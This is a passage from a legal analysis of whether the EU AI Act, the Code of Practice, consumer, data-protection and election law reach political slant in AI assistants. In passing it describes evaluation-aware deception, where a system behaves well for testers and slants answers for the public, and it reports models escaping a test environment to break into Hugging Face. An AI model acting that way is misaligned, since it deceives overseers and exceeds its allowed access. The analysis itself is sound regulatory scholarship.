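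The rest of the examples point the other way, since they are mostly sounds, images and physical sensations that people cannot consciously perceive. *Recital 29* of the AI Act likewise refers to stimuli "beyond human perception". Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a study of therapeutic chatbots, considers subliminal techniques hard to prove in a text chat, where users know they are reading messages. Krook thinks one such technique, priming, might fit a chatbot, because a system can introduce an idea that colours later reactions. But research has cast doubt on whether subliminal techniques work at all, so anyone alleging one would find it hard to prove in court. Krook also contrasts a narrow definition, limited to imperceptible stimuli, with a broader one from Bermúdez and colleagues that is very close to the Commission's wording in paragraph 65. Even under that wording, supporters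 of coverage would have to stretch "subliminal" a long way to include a visible sentence about tax policy. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that influence on opinion-formation is a highly subjective criterion that may be difficult to apply.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are a more natural category. Under paragraph 67, they are techniques "designed or objectively aim[ing]" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law treats misleading AI output, reads the ban as limited to intentional manipulation. The European Commission disagrees, and paragraph 69 covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model may pick up manipulative techniques from training data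 that contains many examples of them, or from human feedback if raters reward answers that merely win them over.

An unintended slant gets into a model at these same stages, which makes paragraph 69 one of the better arguments for coverage. But a model can learn an opinion without learning a technique for making people accept it. An assistant may describe rent control a little unfavourably in every answer and use no technique beyond ordinary description. Paragraph 69 would apply only if the model had also learned a technique such as flattering users before it presents the favoured view, or playing on their fears.

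The same paragraph also excludes "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour from what counts as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, provided that the company took appropriate preventive measures where significant harm was reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A developer that tested for political lean and corrected what it found, but missed some, would have a good claim to the exclusion. Even a developer that ran no tests might have a claim, because the measures are expected only where significant harm is reasonably likely.

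Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. Slanted answers can be entirely true, so *Beyond Accuracy* argues that the ban cannot deal with output that is accurate but misleading, which is probably too pessimistic. In paragraph 80, the European Commission borrows its test of distortion from consumer law and cites a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. An authority could apply the same idea to an assistant that selects its facts from one side.

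In one of the Commission's examples, at paragraph 73, a generative system that incidentally produces false statements may escape the ban on certain conditions, including that it is not intended or deployed for sensitive contexts such as elections. It is debatable whether a general-purpose assistant that answers voters' questions is "deployed in" an election. The Commission also gives as an example of deception a system that detects it is being evaluated and suspends unwanted behaviour until the test is over. An assistant that gave balanced answers to testers and slanted ones to the public would closely fit that description.

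### Whether slant materially distorts behaviour

Most of what supporters of coverage like about the ban is in the third condition. Under paragraph 83, either the intent or the effect of a technique is enough. Under paragraph 84, the effect need not have happened yet if scientific knowledge and information about real use sufficiently indicate that it is likely. Paragraph 78 extends impaired decision-making to "opinion- and belief-formation". According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires people to understand their options and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. A voter who does not know that an assistant is slanted does not understand how it might affect their behaviour.

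However, the European Commission requires "a substantial impact" rather than a minor influence (paragraph 76), and a "substantially reduced ability" to decide (paragraph 78). Experiments with slanted assistants can help to measure the size of the effect, but a large effect would not be enough by itself. A clear and honest argument can also change many people's minds without reducing their ability to decide. An authority would need evidence that the assistant had weakened people's judgement, for example by keeping relevant options from them, and most experiments on persuasion measure only how far opinions move.

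Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision, and a change of opinion is not yet one. The reference to opinion-formation widens the ways a system can impair people, but the impairment must still lead them to vote, donate or do something else they would not otherwise have done. Cumulative slant mostly has its effect well before that stage. Someone who has become less sympathetic to trade unions over a year, for example, may never act on that change.

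Under paragraph 81, authorities are to consider the average individual in the group when a system affects many people. This test is poorly suited to slant that influences only a few people in a very large audience. Suppose again that slanted answers change the mind of one user in a thousand. The Commission explains in a footnote that the test is not statistical, so an authority need not prove that any particular share of users was affected. But it must still judge how a typical person would react, and here the typical person is one of the 999 whose minds did not change.

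Paragraph 81 makes an exception for manipulation that a system tailors to each person. In such cases, an authority may examine the effect on specific individuals, because an average would hide it.

The ban can apply if a provider's objective is to distort behaviour materially, even if the system doesn't have that effect. Under paragraph 82, an objective built into a system's design counts even if the provider never mentions it in marketing or instructions, which would help in a case where an owner had ordered a slant. But an owner who wants more people to agree with the owner's politics, and has the assistant argue for them, is aiming at persuasion rather than material distortion. Internal messages about getting users to vote a certain way without noticing why would be much better evidence of a prohibited objective.

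### Whether slant causes significant harm

Most slant that met the first three conditions would fail the fourth, significant harm. In paragraph 86, the European Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Its examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, and a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Paragraph 91 describes significant harm as significant adverse impacts on people's health or on their financial and economic interests. A person who comes to favour stricter immigration rules after a year of slanted answers may vote for a different party, but has suffered none of these harms.

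The argument for coverage starts from the list being open, since Recital 29 introduces health and financial interests with "in particular". The recital also includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission accepts in paragraph 86 that individual harms can combine with broader societal ones, and a footnote there cites the AI Act's aim of protecting democracy. Paragraph 92 treats cumulative effects, the number of people affected and the difficulty of reversing the damage as relevant to whether harm is significant. Paragraph 93 goes further, calling for a comprehensive approach that includes "systemic, indirect adverse impacts".

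Together these passages support a serious case for adding up small influences. An assistant that leans the same way for years, in conversations with tens of millions of voters, could tip a close election. Those voters are a "group of persons", which Article 5(1)(a) protects alongside individuals. The effect would be widespread and hard to undo, so on this view an authority that assessed each influence separately would be ignoring two of the Commission's own factors.

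The reply depends on one clause in paragraph 91, under which "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If this means effects on individuals, which seems the most natural reading, the factors in paragraph 92 can give a serious harm more weight, but they cannot make trivial effects on a million people count as a significant one. The broader societal harms in the guidelines fit this reading. In paragraph 120, for example, a chatbot that spreads misinformation or hate speech among vulnerable groups causes polarisation, which may lead to violence and deaths. None of the Commission's examples of significant harm consists only of damage to an election or to public debate.

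Accumulation over time is therefore easier to bring within the ban than accumulation across people. Under paragraph 88, psychological harms may build up unnoticed and become severe, so an authority can add together a hundred conversations that gradually make one user ill. Paragraph 91 makes it much harder to add together single conversations with a hundred users, none of whom suffers any noticeable effect. Slant can accumulate in both ways, but its political importance comes mainly from accumulation across people.

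The fourth condition, significant harm, seems to require more than a loss of autonomy, because the third condition already requires a serious loss of autonomy. Supporters of coverage might answer that this loss is a significant harm whatever its consequences, and the Commission does describe autonomy as the interest that the ban protects. But if the loss also counted as the harm, every case that met the third condition would meet the fourth, and the legislators would have had no reason to write the fourth.

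The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with EU data protection law supports the narrow reading. That law gives people rights against automated decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation argues that profiling citizens for political targeting could have such a "significant effect" without causing significant harm under the AI Act. If deliberate targeting of voters can fall below the Act's harm threshold, untargeted slant is even less likely to meet it.

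Some political slant could still cause one of the listed harms. Vaccination is politically and morally controversial in many countries. If an assistant consistently leaned against it and parents left their children unprotected as a result, the harm would be physical, and Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "another person". Slant on whether to keep savings in a bank could likewise cause financial harm. The harm in these cases depends on the subject of the answers, so the ban would apply, if at all, to a small part of what an assistant says about politics.

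Causation is a further difficulty. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. Even there, Krook thinks it would be hard to attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair. Krook compares this case with that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. The coroner at her inquest found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. Krook treats the finding as a precedent for harm caused by many items together, none of which would have been enough alone. A British inquest does not bind any EU authority, but it shows that an official investigation can trace cumulative harm.

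That investigation had a known victim, a known death and a record of what she had seen. An authority investigating slant would have none of these. The legal standard is fairly lenient, since paragraph 94 requires only that the link be plausible and the harm reasonably foreseeable. But both Recital 29 and the guidelines exclude influences outside the provider's control, and many such influences shape people's political opinions, including their families and the price of food.

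### Undisclosed slant is neither lawful persuasion nor banned manipulation

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, by which it means influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It describes persuasion as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotion. Persuasion also involves explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works, giving relevant and accurate information, and helping people evaluate that information (paragraph 128). People must know that someone is trying to influence them (paragraph 130). A practice is more likely to be lawful if it complies with other laws on transparency and fairness (paragraph 131).

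Undisclosed slant does not fit this description. If an owner has ordered a lean and the assistant presents itself as neutral, users do not know that anyone is trying to influence them. If the lean arose by accident in training, the provider may not know that it exists and so may be unable to explain it. But slant of this kind is not necessarily unlawful manipulation.

An influence can fail the test of lawful persuasion and still fall outside the ban, which applies only if all four of its conditions are met. In paragraph 134 of its guidelines, the European Commission places manipulative and deceptive systems outside the ban "in principle" if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Article 5(1)(a) names such techniques, but the ban does not apply because the users come to no significant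 harm. Most undisclosed slant also falls outside Article 5(1)(a), though it may be manipulative in the everyday sense and other laws may forbid it.

The description of lawful persuasion also shows how a provider could comply without making its assistant neutral if an authority did apply the ban to slant. In paragraph 95 the Commission encourages providers to be open about how a system works and to give users control over it. An assistant that told users it was built to argue from a conservative or a socialist position would come much closer to lawful persuasion than one with a milder, undisclosed lean. xAI went part of the way in 2025 by publishing Grok's system prompts, although few users are likely to read them.

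Disclosure may not protect people as well as the distinction assumes. Krook cites a study funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when it was labelled as AI. Those labels disclosed the use of AI, not a political lean, and a warning about bias might have a different effect. But the finding is a reason to doubt that people can resist an influence just because they are aware of it.

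### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A breach is easier to prove in one respect, because an authority need not show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 that such people are already less able to protect themselves. The ban still requires material distortion and significant harm.

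One of the Commission's examples is close to political slant. In paragraph 112, a chatbot that personalises its conversations identifies discontent among migrant users and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence against parts of the population. The example shows that the Commission thinks Article 5 could apply to political influence by a chatbot. But this chatbot exploits a particular group's hardship and promotes violence, which supplies the harm. A chatbot that mildly favoured one mainstream party would do neither.

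Ordinary slant also reaches everyone who asks, whereas Article 5(1)(b) concerns systems that exploit vulnerabilities. Under paragraph 110, a system that disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. A political leaning is not itself a protected vulnerability. Paragraph 109 also excludes loneliness and grievances that anyone may have, but temporary unemployment and debt can count. An assistant that singled out unemployed users and exploited their fears about immigration could therefore meet the vulnerability condition, though it would still have to cause significant harm.

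### Criticism of the harm threshold

Krook thinks the AI Act will probably fail to prevent harm from long manipulative conversations, even though one of its recitals mentions harm that accumulates, because significant harm is hard to prove when each conversation seems insignificant. Krook is concerned with harm to mental health, which the Act at least recognises. The objection is stronger for political slant, because a complainant would first have to persuade the authority that the slant was a harm at all, and then prove the size of that harm. Krook relies on a 2023 draft of the recital, but the final version kept the wording on accumulation, so the argument still applies.

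*Beyond Accuracy* also criticises the high bar for harm, and finds that the systems it discusses are very likely to escape the ban. It describes the law too narrowly in places, since manipulative and deceptive techniques count even when they are not subliminal, and the Commission does not require intent. But it agrees about the harm threshold with Krook and the Future of Privacy Forum, which calls the overall threshold high and parts of it highly subjective.

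Legislators may have had good reason to limit the ban to significant harm. Paragraph 136 of the guidelines contrasts the ban with consumer law, which has no such threshold but covers only commercial settings. The AI Act's ban protects any person in any context, including politics. Without the threshold, an authority could fine a company because its product had changed people's minds in a way the authority considered improper. The European Commission notes in paragraph 51 that the Act must respect fundamental rights, and freedom of expression would weigh heavily against such a fine.

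The EU has since shown that it prefers to extend Article 5 by banning specific kinds of material. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new provisions, which Jarovsky (2026) reproduces in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, name the forbidden material and have no separate test of distorted behaviour or significant harm.

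The legislators could have left such images to the existing bans and argued about psychological harm case by case, but they wanted an explicit rule. They also defended it as a justified limit on freedom of expression, partly because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Slant would be much harder to treat this way because legislators would have to define what counts as an unslanted answer, which, unlike describing a forbidden image, would involve taking a political position.

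### Applying the ban to cases A, B and C

The three test cases differ most on the second condition and least on the fourth.

| Condition | Case A: unintended lean from training | Case B: lean ordered by the owner | Case C: concealed lean tailored to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered act | Met | Met | Met |
| Covered technique | Probably not met, unless the model learned to manipulate | Arguable, depending on how the assistant promotes the view | Probably met |
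| Material distortion | Unlikely, since the influence is minor | Unlikely from a mild lean, but the owner's objective may count | Possible, since an authority can examine individual users |
| Significant harm | Not met in ordinary political cases | Not met in ordinary political cases | Not met in ordinary political cases |
| Likely result | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned, unless a listed harm follows |

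In case A, the ban gives the developer little reason to check for a lean. Missing safeguards matter under the ban only if significant harm was reasonably likely, and the developer can argue that a lean on immigration policy never threatened such harm. By contrast, a service designated under the DSA would risk breaching Article 34 if it failed to check.

Case B depends on what the owner ordered. xAI's July 2025 instruction about media bias concerned how Grok should treat its sources, and xAI published it, so it is hard to call the instruction manipulative or concealed. By contrast, an instruction to suppress one party's arguments and deny doing so would probably count as a deceptive technique, and the written order would be good evidence of an objective to distort. An authority would still have to show harm to health, property or finances, or persuade a court that damage to an election is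 enough.

Case C comes closest to the ban. In paragraph 68, the European Commission gives the example of "personalised manipulation", where a system uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. An assistant that remembers a parent's fears about crime and returns to them whenever politics comes up would fit this description well. In the Commission's example, however, the system influences people "to a point of creating significant harm". The ban could apply if the assistant frightened the parent into serious mental illness, but it would apply for the same reason to an assistant that caused such an illness with stories about burglars and never mentioned a political party.

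## The case for using duties on model makers and consumer law

The AI Act's ban on manipulation does not cover most slant because an authority would have to show that a forbidden technique had caused significant harm or was likely to. Two other parts of EU law do not require that proof. The AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable models to look for and reduce large-scale risks from those models. Consumer law obliges businesses to deal honestly with their customers, so it may apply when a company misdescribes its assistant or conceals that someone has paid for a recommendation.

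### Model-level systemic risk

The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as ChatGPT, from the general-purpose model inside it. Article 3(65) defines model-level systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those at least equal to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or could foreseeably damage, for example, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

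The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for such models assumed in *Safety & Security Chapter* that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Their examples from July 2025 were models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These duties therefore apply to the models behind Claude and the Gemini app, two services that appear to fall outside the DSA's strictest duties.

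Article 55 requires the makers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and mitigate model-level systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties depends on there being a victim or on anyone's intent. The definition also fits the way slant can spread, since a bank's chatbot, a school's tutoring program and a newspaper's search tool may all inherit a lean from the same model.

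The main obstacle is the word "specific", because a political lean does not seem specific to the most advanced capabilities. Small and outdated models can have one too. The drafters want the Commission to state that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. A company that took this view could leave ordinary slant out of its assessment.

Supporters of coverage can answer that, although the lean is not new, it has a larger effect in a frontier model than in a weak one if more capable models persuade people better or if people consult them on more subjects. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that persuasive power rises with capability. It is also stronger for a model that argues hard for its view than for one that describes rent control a little unfavourably.

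### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The guidance is the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, though signing does not prove compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

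The Code defines this fourth risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it mentions damage to democratic processes.

Several of these phrases fit cumulative slant well. Distorted beliefs are enough to qualify, whereas the ban on manipulation requires a decision. The reference to large populations allows a company to add up small effects across many users, which the Commission's guidelines make very difficult under the ban. Harmful manipulation is also on the fixed list, so a signatory cannot skip it even if its own model seems harmless.

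But the definition refers to risks from "enabling" such distortion, the same word the Code uses for weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is that a model gives dangerous people abilities they would otherwise lack. The rest of the definition likewise concerns models that significantly enhance capabilities for persuasion and deception. "Strategic" also implies a plan. The most natural example is a campaign that uses a model to write a million personalised messages, not an assistant that leans slightly in its everyday answers.

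The Code also covers more than misuse by outsiders. Its appendix on sources of risk (Samwald et al.) lists a model's own tendencies as well as its capabilities. The tendencies include discriminatory bias, obscuring sources of information, and using capabilities in harmful ways, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive". The glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the company that signed the Code, so the person who misuses a model can be the company's owner.

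The definition is best read as covering a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, but not one that merely expresses opinions. Case A, the unintended lean from training, usually falls outside it. Case B, where the owner orders the lean, involves a strategy and a large target population. A plan to move voters before an election without their noticing would be a good example of distortion, though a mild lean would be a poor one. Case C, the concealed lean tailored to each user, fits almost every phrase of the definition, because the user cannot detect the personalised targeting, which runs over many conversations. Unlike the ban, the Code does not require the company to expect injury or financial loss before it assesses the risk.

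The Code could also cover case A through risks that signatories identify themselves. Besides the four fixed risks, they must look for others, and the Code's examples of where to look include freedom of information, discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. A company could identify political slant under any of these headings. But any risk identified this way must meet the full legal definition, including being specific to high-impact capabilities, so the earlier objection still applies.

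If slant does count, the company must describe how the harm might come about, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again. The tests must reflect how people are expected to use the model, including the software around it. That matters in case B, because testing the model alone would miss a slant that exists only in the system prompt. However, the full assessment comes before launch, and an owner can change the prompt at any time afterwards. The Code requires monitoring after launch, but whether a company would notice such a change as a risk depends on what it has decided to monitor.

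Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could examine its model's political answers thoroughly, find a lean and conclude that it was tolerable. The Commission could challenge that conclusion, but the Code does not give it a figure or baseline for doing so.

### What companies have done and what the Commission can now enforce

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. If Meta makes a model in this class, it must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in another way.

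The companies' 2025 frameworks treat manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. In April, before it signed the Code, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. An ordinary slant would not trigger stronger safeguards under either approach.

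These duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). When the Commission announced the change, it included harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

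The new powers help most with gathering evidence. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents and test a model directly, so it does not have to rely only on the model's public answers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes new complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on the models, as well as a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee who had seen an owner's instruction to favour one party could use that channel, and would probably be the best source of evidence in case B.

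Limited capacity is a serious obstacle to enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An office that learns of a break-in this way is unlikely to detect a model's slight slant on tax policy on its own, and it has good reason to put cyberattacks first.

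### Recital 118 and the overlap with the DSA

A company could face two risk assessments for the same assistant, one under the AI Act and one under the DSA. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to a model that is part of a very large platform or search engine. Authorities should then presume that the company has met its corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

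Slant is unlikely to trigger that exception, because civic discourse and elections are already DSA risk categories. For a designated service, the recital therefore makes the DSA assessment the main place to deal with slant. That is probably the better place, since the DSA does not require a risk to be specific to frontier capabilities.

The presumption covers a model only to the extent that it is part of the designated service. For example, Google's DSA assessment of its search engine should not satisfy its AI Act duties for the separate Gemini app. Anthropic has no designated service, so it cannot use the presumption for Claude.

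OpenAI's position will depend on how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. If the company argued that ordinary chat lies outside the DSA, it could not consistently rely on a DSA assessment to satisfy the AI Act for those chats. Article 55 would then apply to the model in full. But neither law might cover slant, because the conversation could lie outside the DSA and the slant might not count under the AI Act as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A broad reading of "related systems" under the DSA would bring slant within the law more reliably than anything in Article 55.

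### Consumer law and the limits of a "transactional decision"

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, leaving out information they need, or pressuring them. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, explains that the current directive covers traders outside the EU that target consumers inside it. The directive applies to assistants of any size, and a business can breach it without intent or significant harm.

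Under the directive, a practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Voting is not such a decision, and neither is coming to believe that immigration should fall. The directive therefore does not apply when an assistant persuades a user to oppose a carbon tax, though it clearly does when the assistant persuades the user to buy a gas boiler because the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation.

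The Commission's 2021 guidance extends the term further to include a decision to keep using an online service. On that reading, an assistant could break the law by misleading people into staying, even if they pay nothing. If it pretended to share each user's politics because agreement kept them talking, a consumer authority could object that this misleads customers into staying. But the authority would be protecting their choice of service, not their political judgement.

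A false claim of neutrality is a more promising case. If a company advertises its assistant as politically neutral and the assistant consistently favours one side, the company may have misled people about a main characteristic of its product. Someone who chose a subscription because of that claim has taken a transactional decision. The directive also lets courts and authorities require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims. The company would then have to produce the tests that support its claim of neutrality, and the authority would not have to prove bias from outside the company.

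Consumer law also makes it easier to set a baseline, because the state can hold a company to the standard it advertised instead of deciding what balance means for every assistant. A promise to give equal space to the largest political parties would be fairly easy to check. A claim such as "We seek the truth" would be much harder to check, and a court might dismiss it as a boast that no reasonable customer takes literally. The company could comply by changing either the product or the advertisement, so the authority would not have to prescribe any political answer.

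In case A, a company can therefore break the law in good faith, since a sincere but false claim still misleads. Case B is stronger because a written order to favour one party, alongside an advertisement promising neutrality, would be close to ideal evidence. If the company made no claim about politics, an authority could argue that it had left out information customers needed, because some would have cancelled had they known of the order. That argument is less certain, since the authority would have to show that knowing of the order would have affected the average customer's decision to buy. An owner who advertised the lean would not mislead anyone about it.

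Case C adds little unless the company has promised not to personalise political answers, or uses what it knows about someone to sell them something. The weakness in all three cases is that a company can avoid most of the risk by promising less. For example, it could remove the best legal claim against it by deleting "unbiased" from its website, without changing any of the assistant's answers.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

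Commercial steering became a more pressing question in Europe in August 2026. *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (Kitson, 2026) describes an expansion after a six-month trial that began in the United States and spread to eight other regions. On 21 August, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the launch was days away. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the advertisements, not Plus or Pro subscribers, according to the OpenAI announcement that Penfrat (2026) quotes.

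A payment that changes an assistant's answer is a harder case than a labelled advertisement beside the answer. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a product's higher ranking. An assistant that recommended a sponsor's boiler in response to a search, without disclosing the payment, would probably fall under that rule. Payments to promote a party or a political cause raise separate questions under the rules on political advertising.

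Advertising could also affect answers that nobody has paid for. A company that earns a lot from carmakers' advertisements might prefer an assistant that criticises cars less. If this changed what people bought, consumer law could apply, though proof would be difficult. It would not apply if the slant only made people less willing to support a low-traffic zone. The DSA may help. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a repository of the advertisements. The repository would show who advertised in ChatGPT, but not whether their money had influenced other answers.

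### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The directive remains the law until the new rules apply.

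The proposal would strengthen enforcement more than it would widen the law's reach over political opinion. The European Commission could itself investigate certain infringements that affect much of the EU and fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The same sentence goes on to cover practices that "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", which suggests that the deception must also concern economic behaviour, so the article may not cover an assistant that manipulates people's politics. The Commission also confines the new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers.

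The most useful new rule concerns AI agents that make purchases for people. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if the consumer had told it to buy without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) compares this to a duty of loyalty, a human agent's obligation to put the client first. The rule would not cover an assistant that only gives advice about politics, because such an assistant concludes no contracts, but it shows how lawmakers can regulate hidden steering without judging the advice itself.

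Even within consumer protection, advocates and scholars have doubts about the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that it still leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect people well when they use AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal's objection applies with some force to slant, because people cannot refuse a slant they have not noticed the way they can refuse a sponsored purchase when asked.

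### Data protection and inferred political opinions

Data protection law covers part of case C that consumer law misses. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that sensitive facts a company can infer from other data also count, so guessing someone's politics from questions about rent and schools does not avoid the rule. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act leaves this law intact, and that a practice outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful for lack of a legal basis. An assistant that built a political profile from past conversations and used it to choose its arguments would therefore need a valid exception, whichever side it favoured. General consent to a memory feature would probably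 not be enough, because explicit consent must cover the specific purpose. The Digital Fairness Act would ban using such data to target advertisements, but not using it to shape ordinary answers. Article 9 would not apply if an assistant tailored its case to something harmless, such as a user's job or taste for short answers, without inferring any political opinion. It also does not help in cases A and B when everyone gets the same slanted answer.

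## The case for treating influence on voting as a matter of election law

Election law covers the vote itself, while consumer law protects people's purchases and data protection law protects their personal information. Some regulators and campaign groups want the law to focus on elections, because slant is easier to define there and few people dispute that elections should be fair.

The case for using election law is mostly practical. An election has a date, a fixed list of parties or candidates, and published programmes. If a voter describes their views to an assistant and asks which party fits best, anyone can compare the answer with the parties' stated positions. There is no similar reference for checking an answer about whether rent control works. Many democracies also already limit what people may spend or conceal when they try to win votes, so a rule for chatbots would extend familiar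 regulation. Some voters do ask assistants for this kind of advice. In a Dutch survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice.

### Tests in the Netherlands and Hungary

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Users of these aids answer about 30 policy questions and see which parties come closest to their views. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice.

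According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots' first choice in over 56 percent of cases was either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the share was over 80 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. If every profile had led to its own party, any two of the 15 parties then in parliament would together have come first in about 13 percent of cases.

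The chatbots tended to recommend one big left-wing party to left-wing profiles and one big right-wing party to right-wing profiles, neglecting the centre rather than leaning left or right. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. The chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party, surprisingly often, so party size does not fully explain the pattern.

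The profiles were artificial, and real voters rarely type out a complete set of views. The voting aids are also an imperfect baseline, because somebody has to choose their questions and matching method. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) points out that the choice of method affects which party an aid recommends. A chatbot that disagrees with StemWijzer is therefore not always wrong. But failing to name a party whose positions the voter has just listed is a mistake by almost any standard, and the authority could show this mistake without taking a view on any policy.

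Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. According to NL Times' *voting aid*, it warned in March 2026, before municipal elections, that chatbots ignored local parties.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based campaign group known as Liberties, ran a smaller test before Hungary's election in April 2026. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini five political profiles that exactly copied party positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting aid. One prompt asked whom to vote for, and another asked for a percentage match with each party. The researchers ran each prompt ten times per profile on each assistant,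 which produced 200 answers. The preliminary report concentrates on the profiles of Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and Tisza, its main challenger.

When the researchers asked whom to vote for, the results were as follows.

| Assistant and profile | Answers that put the matching party first | Answers that mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|
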